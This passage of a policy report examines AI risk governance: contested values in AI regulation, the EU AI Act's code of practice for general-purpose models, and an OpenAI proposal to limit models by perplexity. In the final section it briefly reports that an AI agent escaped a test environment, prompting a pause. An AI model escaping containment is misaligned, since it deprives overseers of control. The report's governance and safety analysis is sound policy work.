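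In Renn's scheme, people deliberate about an ambiguous risk because they disagree about values, whereas under adaptation they deliberate to help a system cope with changing circumstances. A city could adapt successfully to driverless cars, learning from each accident and adjusting its roads, without ever asking residents whether they wanted the cars.

The six responses help researchers classify what governments do and compare countries. Unlike the principles, they do not provide a standard for judging whether a government treated the people concerned properly, which is what van Asselt and Renn wanted from risk governance.

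This line of research extends to AI through Taeihagh and Lim's 2019 article on governing autonomous vehicles, which the four researchers name as one of the first applications of their framework. The article covers safety, liability, privacy, cybersecurity and effects on industry. It takes a list of possible government responses from the framework, but that list does not include the three principles.

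### Whose values an AI regulator applies

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, work in the same tradition and also treat risk governance as societal, carried out by public, semi-private and private actors in complex configurations. They focus on normative ambiguity, arguing that AI regulation tries to protect fundamental rights and social values whose meaning people legitimately dispute, so regulators must make value judgements before they can assess the risks.

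Regulators need clear criteria to avoid arbitrary decisions, and developers need to know what to build. Existing texts only partly meet these needs. Ethical guidelines for AI are not binding and differ in the values they include. Laws on data protection and discrimination are often compromises between interests, and legislators wrote many of the provisions for judges who review individual cases after the event. Court rulings on fundamental rights give better guidance but still leave a choice between several defensible interpretations.

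Human dignity is the hardest of their four examples. A well-known legal formula forbids treating a person as a mere object for someone else's goals. An algorithm that judges an applicant by data about other people seems to come close to this, but officials also reduce people to numbers when deciding without AI. Orwat and colleagues want society to define in advance when to forbid fully automated decisions. They suggest this might apply when nobody can explain the criteria and their relative weight to the person affected, or when the decision concerns something essential to a decent life.

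Privacy has at least two relevant meanings: control over one's personal data, and the freedom to develop an identity and take part in politics without being inhibited by unknown uses of that data. Engineers have developed measures of privacy that deal with anonymity and confidentiality. These would not help someone who stops reading about a political cause for fear of how a company might classify people who read about it.

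Developers can choose from many measures of fairness, several of which compare an algorithm's error rates across groups. These measures rest on different ideas of justice, and equalising one rate may create a new inequality elsewhere. They also tend to assume that using the algorithm is legitimate. A Finnish tribunal questioned this assumption in a case about automated credit decisions, holding that statistics about other people were an inadequate basis for assessing one individual's creditworthiness. A bank that treats risk governance as an internal matter loses this perspective.

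The last example, the common good, is the vaguest. AI may help tailor services more closely to each individual and so displace arrangements based on solidarity, for example in health care. Laws that protect individuals may miss this loss because no single person has clearly been wronged. The authors see too little research and public agreement on the common good for a regulator to derive criteria.

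Value judgements also affect the design of regulation. A regulator that concentrates on high-risk uses, as the EU does, accepts less protection for some people from lesser risks in return for innovation and lower administrative costs. It could instead give everyone the same rights whatever the level of risk. According to Orwat and colleagues, the European Commission thought this alternative would enforce existing fundamental-rights law more effectively, but rejected it because of the costs and burdens.

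They are especially wary of quantifying risks to rights. They accept that thresholds make inspections easier and help developers compare designs. But a number can look neutral when the judgements behind it are hidden, and a single official measure of fairness may gradually shape what people think fairness is. The right measure also depends on the setting. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease, whereas criminal courts worry more about convicting an innocent person. A sliding scale may even lead people to think that a slight violation of a right is acceptable.

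These objections apply less strongly to the numerical tolerances that Campos and colleagues propose. Nearly everyone agrees that deaths and ruined infrastructure are bad, so there is less dispute about what to measure. The dispute is about how much risk to accept and for whose benefit, and both groups want that decision to be democratically legitimate. An explicit number also gives critics something to challenge. Without one, developers still accept some level of risk through the safeguards they choose, but outsiders can't easily see what it is. Numbers therefore seem useful for accidents and attacks, while a regulator concerned with dignity would do better to explain its reasoning in words.

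Orwat and colleagues want society to make the fundamental value choices through democratic processes. This is difficult because, as they also argue, the right conception of fairness varies between sectors and even within one. In medicine, a health ministry might reasonably compare outcomes across groups, while a doctor considers the individual patient. A parliament can debate fairness in general, but it cannot choose an acceptable error rate for every AI system used in hospitals. A standards body, a hospital or a developer will have to make that choice, which is itself a value judgement, so patients and doctors would need a say at that level too.

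## The principles tried on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

If parliament cannot settle every value judgement about AI, developers must make some of them. The EU's AI Act leaves many of these choices to developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. A voluntary code explains how developers can comply with the Act's rules for these models. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is therefore a good case for trying out van Asselt and Renn's principles. The verdicts below are this report's own, except where a named source makes the point.

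### Systemic risk in the Act's sense

Van Asselt and Renn call a risk systemic because of the state of knowledge about it, whereas the Act's definition depends on where a harm comes from and how far it can spread. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the firms that build on a model. The harms covered by the definition include "actual or reasonably foreseeable" damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

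The two meanings only partly overlap. Suppose a welfare office uses a small, old model to rank applicants. If experts disagree about its errors and citizens disagree about its fairness, van Asselt and Renn would call the risk systemic. It would not be systemic under the Act, because it does not depend on advanced capabilities. A leading model that finds security holes in hospital software could pose a systemic risk under the Act even if engineers fully understood the danger. The Act also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, the calculation that the WRR wanted to stop using as the general standard.

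Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, object that the definition largely ignores how unpredictable these risks are and how they cascade between connected systems. The objection about cascades seems overstated, because they quote only the definition's list of harms and leave out its condition about spread. The code also has developers consider whether a risk could set off chain reactions. Their point about unpredictability is stronger, since developers can hardly foresee the effects of abilities they do not expect. For example, the mathematician Terence Tao thought the problems in one mathematics test would resist AI for at least several years, but OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models.

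The rules cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its impact or capabilities are equivalent, as the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold, make it easier for providers to contest, or explore measures of capability. The threshold could also miss capable models,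 because more efficient training lets developers build them with less computing. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, warns that firms learn to design around regulatory categories, so that harm moves elsewhere. Paz argues mainly from the theory of complex systems, but developers could design around a known computing threshold in this way.

### What providers have to do

All providers of general-purpose models have duties on transparency and copyright. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these duties came into force on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine providers starting a year later.

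The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary for providers, and following the code does not conclusively prove that they comply with the AI Act. ALLAI nevertheless calls it the default and straightforward way to demonstrate compliance.

A provider that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce risks. Before releasing a model, it identifies and analyses the systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

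The provider reports its results and reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. The chapter also divides responsibilities within the company, much as Campos and colleagues propose.

### Who took part, and who still can

Drafting the code took nine months. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an undated summary, mentions more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and international observers. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake for the safety chapter. The experts revised the text over several rounds, and the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited further feedback through channels including an EU survey and workshops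 for providers.

This is far closer to inclusion than the arrangements inside companies described by McGee and by Campos and colleagues, because outsiders could comment while the text was still changing. But the number of participants is a poor measure of their influence. The separate workshops gave providers another way to make their case. This is sensible on Renn and Schweizer's functionalist view of participation, because providers know their models best. On their deliberative view it is a weakness, because civil society groups need a chance to answer the providers' arguments.

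Large developers can also pay staff to follow nine months of drafting, but many charities cannot. To determine whether industry dominated, someone would need to trace the changes between drafts and find out who asked for each. The chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" in their statement but do not describe them.

The Act also limited what participants could decide. They could discuss how providers should assess systemic risk, but could not change its legal definition. Someone who thought the main danger lay in ordinary models used by public offices had little to gain from joining.

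Once the code is in use, providers make most decisions about inclusion. The European Commission's text recognises the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives of civil society". But it lists interviews with laypeople and community consultations only as examples of how a provider may gather information, alongside web searches and market analyses. The provider must also say whether outsiders influence its decision to proceed with a model, but it can apparently answer that they don't.

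Independent evaluators have a stronger position. Once a model is released, the code normally requires its provider to give enough of them free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and usually cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The code also calls for outside evaluators before release, and a provider that uses none must explain why an exception applies.

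Experts had recommended such checks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) found that between 62% and 87% of the experts surveyed, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. The code therefore gives expert evaluators more secure access than it gives people who might suffer the harm.

The public also learns less than the regulator. Providers give the AI Office nearly complete reports, but they have to publish summaries only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove from these summaries sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

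### Which knowledge counts, and who decides

The code does better on integrating different kinds of technical knowledge. Providers gather information about a risk from sources such as incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and surveys of vulnerable groups, and must use it to design their tests. The tests may include attempts to break a model's safeguards and experiments on how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Providers must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They can describe the risk in words, such as "moderate", so they do not have to invent an exact probability.

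Values are harder to include in this process. Researchers might find that one in five people changes their mind after a long conversation with a model, but the same persuasive ability could help a smoker quit or help a political party mislead voters. People may also disagree about whether it is harmful manipulation for a chatbot to use only true arguments but adapt them to each voter's fears. A better persuasion test would not settle this, because the disagreement is about values.

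The code still requires providers to define measurable levels of risk, based on a model's capabilities, for all four risks they must consider. They may use another kind of criterion only for other risks. Measurable levels make sense for cyberattacks, where developers can test whether a model breaks into a system. They suit manipulation less well, for the reasons Orwat and colleagues give about turning contested values into numbers. A provider could also interview the people a model tries to persuade, but it would still have to define the levels by capability.

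The provider also decides what level of risk is acceptable. It sets the criteria, justifies them to the AI Office, allows a safety margin for errors and changes, and applies them to its own model. Two providers could therefore accept different levels of the same risk, and people elsewhere could be harmed by the choice to accept more. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the level instead.

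There is a reasonable case for starting with providers, since regulators do not yet have an established threshold to impose and providers know their own models better. A written justification also gives the AI Office something to challenge. But a company that earns money from releasing a model has an interest in finding the model's risks acceptable. The code commits the company to explaining its criteria, but not to showing that the people exposed to the risk would find them reasonable.

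The IRGC framework weighs benefits against a risk, but the code largely leaves them out of the acceptance decision. Its criteria do not require a provider to say what a model's benefits are or who receives them. This stops a provider from excusing a serious danger by promising large profits or medical advances, but it also makes a central part of the value judgement harder to examine.

Providers may exclude many other concerns earlier, when they identify the risks. Under the code, they are to consider discrimination, privacy, the environment and even animal welfare, then ask whether each risk is specific to advanced capabilities. Older models can discriminate too, so a provider could reasonably conclude that discrimination is outside the chapter. Other laws may deal with it, but the provider's assessment under the chapter would then not combine it with the technical risks.

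### What gets reconsidered

The code has detailed duties for reviewing earlier decisions, as the edition from the Future of Life Institute shows.

| Duty | When it applies | What the provider reconsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and lighter tests | Throughout a model's life, with tests at points chosen in advance | Whether the model needs a fuller assessment |
| Updating the report on a model | When the reasons for accepting its risks weaken; usually every six months for the most capable models | The model's risks and safeguards |
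| Reviewing the framework | At least every 12 months after a release, or earlier if there are signs of serious problems | Whether the company's methods are adequate and its staff followed them |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm | What happened, why, and what to do about it |

A provider's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider also investigates the causes and uses what it learns in later assessments.

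The most useful duty for reflection, though less conspicuous, requires a provider that justifies releasing a model to also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the provider must update the report. Such a list would give outsiders an unusually clear way to tell whether a review is due, but only the AI Office is sure to see all of it.

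These duties can change more than the measurements. An incident or an open-ended test may reveal a risk the provider had not considered, and the yearly review could lead it to change the framework's criteria for acceptable risk. But the provider conducts the review itself, and the main grounds for starting one early are new incidents, changed capabilities and weaker safeguards. Someone who thinks the existing level of risk is unfair has no new incident to report, so their objection does not clearly require an early review.

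Revising the code itself would allow a wider discussion, including of which risks every provider must consider. The chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to set a regular schedule, such as every two years, and to take advice from independent experts and other stakeholders. They wanted emergency updates only in very rare cases. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computing used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold each year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, it would grow 16- to 25-fold between reviews two years apart. The chairs and vice-chairs also recommended a foresight unit in the AI Office because, in their view, it was "nobody's job" there to follow the latest developments and consider their implications.

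Kolt and colleagues explain why waiting for better evidence can be a mistake. They treat AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer. A power cut can disrupt the internet, for example, and so cause further power cuts. If harm from an AI system spreads in a similar way, each delay may multiply the damage, while extra safeguards often add costs at a steadier rate. Regulators may therefore need to act on interim test results before researchers can estimate the full risk. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early, when infections are few and little is known about the disease.

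The argument is strongest for AI connected to infrastructure, where failures could spread quickly. It is less convincing for a model in a closed setting, and Kolt and colleagues accept that the degree of connection is central. Early restrictions can also do increasing harm over time, for example if they delay a tool that would have helped scientists develop other medicines. Regulators need to compare the harm from delaying restrictions with the harm from delaying useful tools, instead of assuming that only the first grows.

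Kolt and colleagues also want regulation to adapt as information arrives. They note that the Act will be difficult to amend, but that officials can change certain provisions and rely on outside standards and the code. The Act does not specify what information should lead to such changes. They see some advantage in this, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every development. But it also means officials can keep collecting reports without ever having to decide that they have enough information to change the rules. A regulator also needs people to read the reports, and the chairs and vice-chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

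This is a strong case for reflection and early precaution, but it helps less with inclusion. Kolt and colleagues write mainly about what policymakers should know and when they should act. Their argument does not determine whose losses should count most when early action helps some people and harms others.

### A limit based on one number

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a much simpler basis for shared limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommended comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which tends to go with greater general ability.

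Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted this measure eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

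The case for a single number is that rivals can agree on it and check it. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". Developers will pause more readily if their competitors have to stop at the same point. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think developers could manipulate perplexity, but less easily than a promise to produce a convincing safety case. Perplexity also has an advantage over the Act's computing threshold. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that much recent progress seems to come from using computing more efficiently, which a limit on computing alone would miss.

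A simple comparison of the numbers would be misleading, however. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan pointed out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two problems that Anthropic sees in limiting the earlier stage. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which makes it difficult in other ways to ensure that models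 behave as intended, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lorica also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same result on text prediction but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

Even a perfect measure of ability would describe only part of a systemic risk. It would not show how many hospitals depend on a model, how well its safeguards work or who would suffer if they failed. It would also leave specific dangers uncertain. Kolt and colleagues point out that particular abilities can appear suddenly, even though prediction improves fairly regularly. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as perplexity falls but does not know what they will be.

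Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. As Constantin reports, their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer broke the rules. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, and Larsen and colleagues likewise see it as one possible part of a larger system. There, perplexity could determine when developers must stop for a review, but people would still have to decide who takes part and what evidence would justify continuing.
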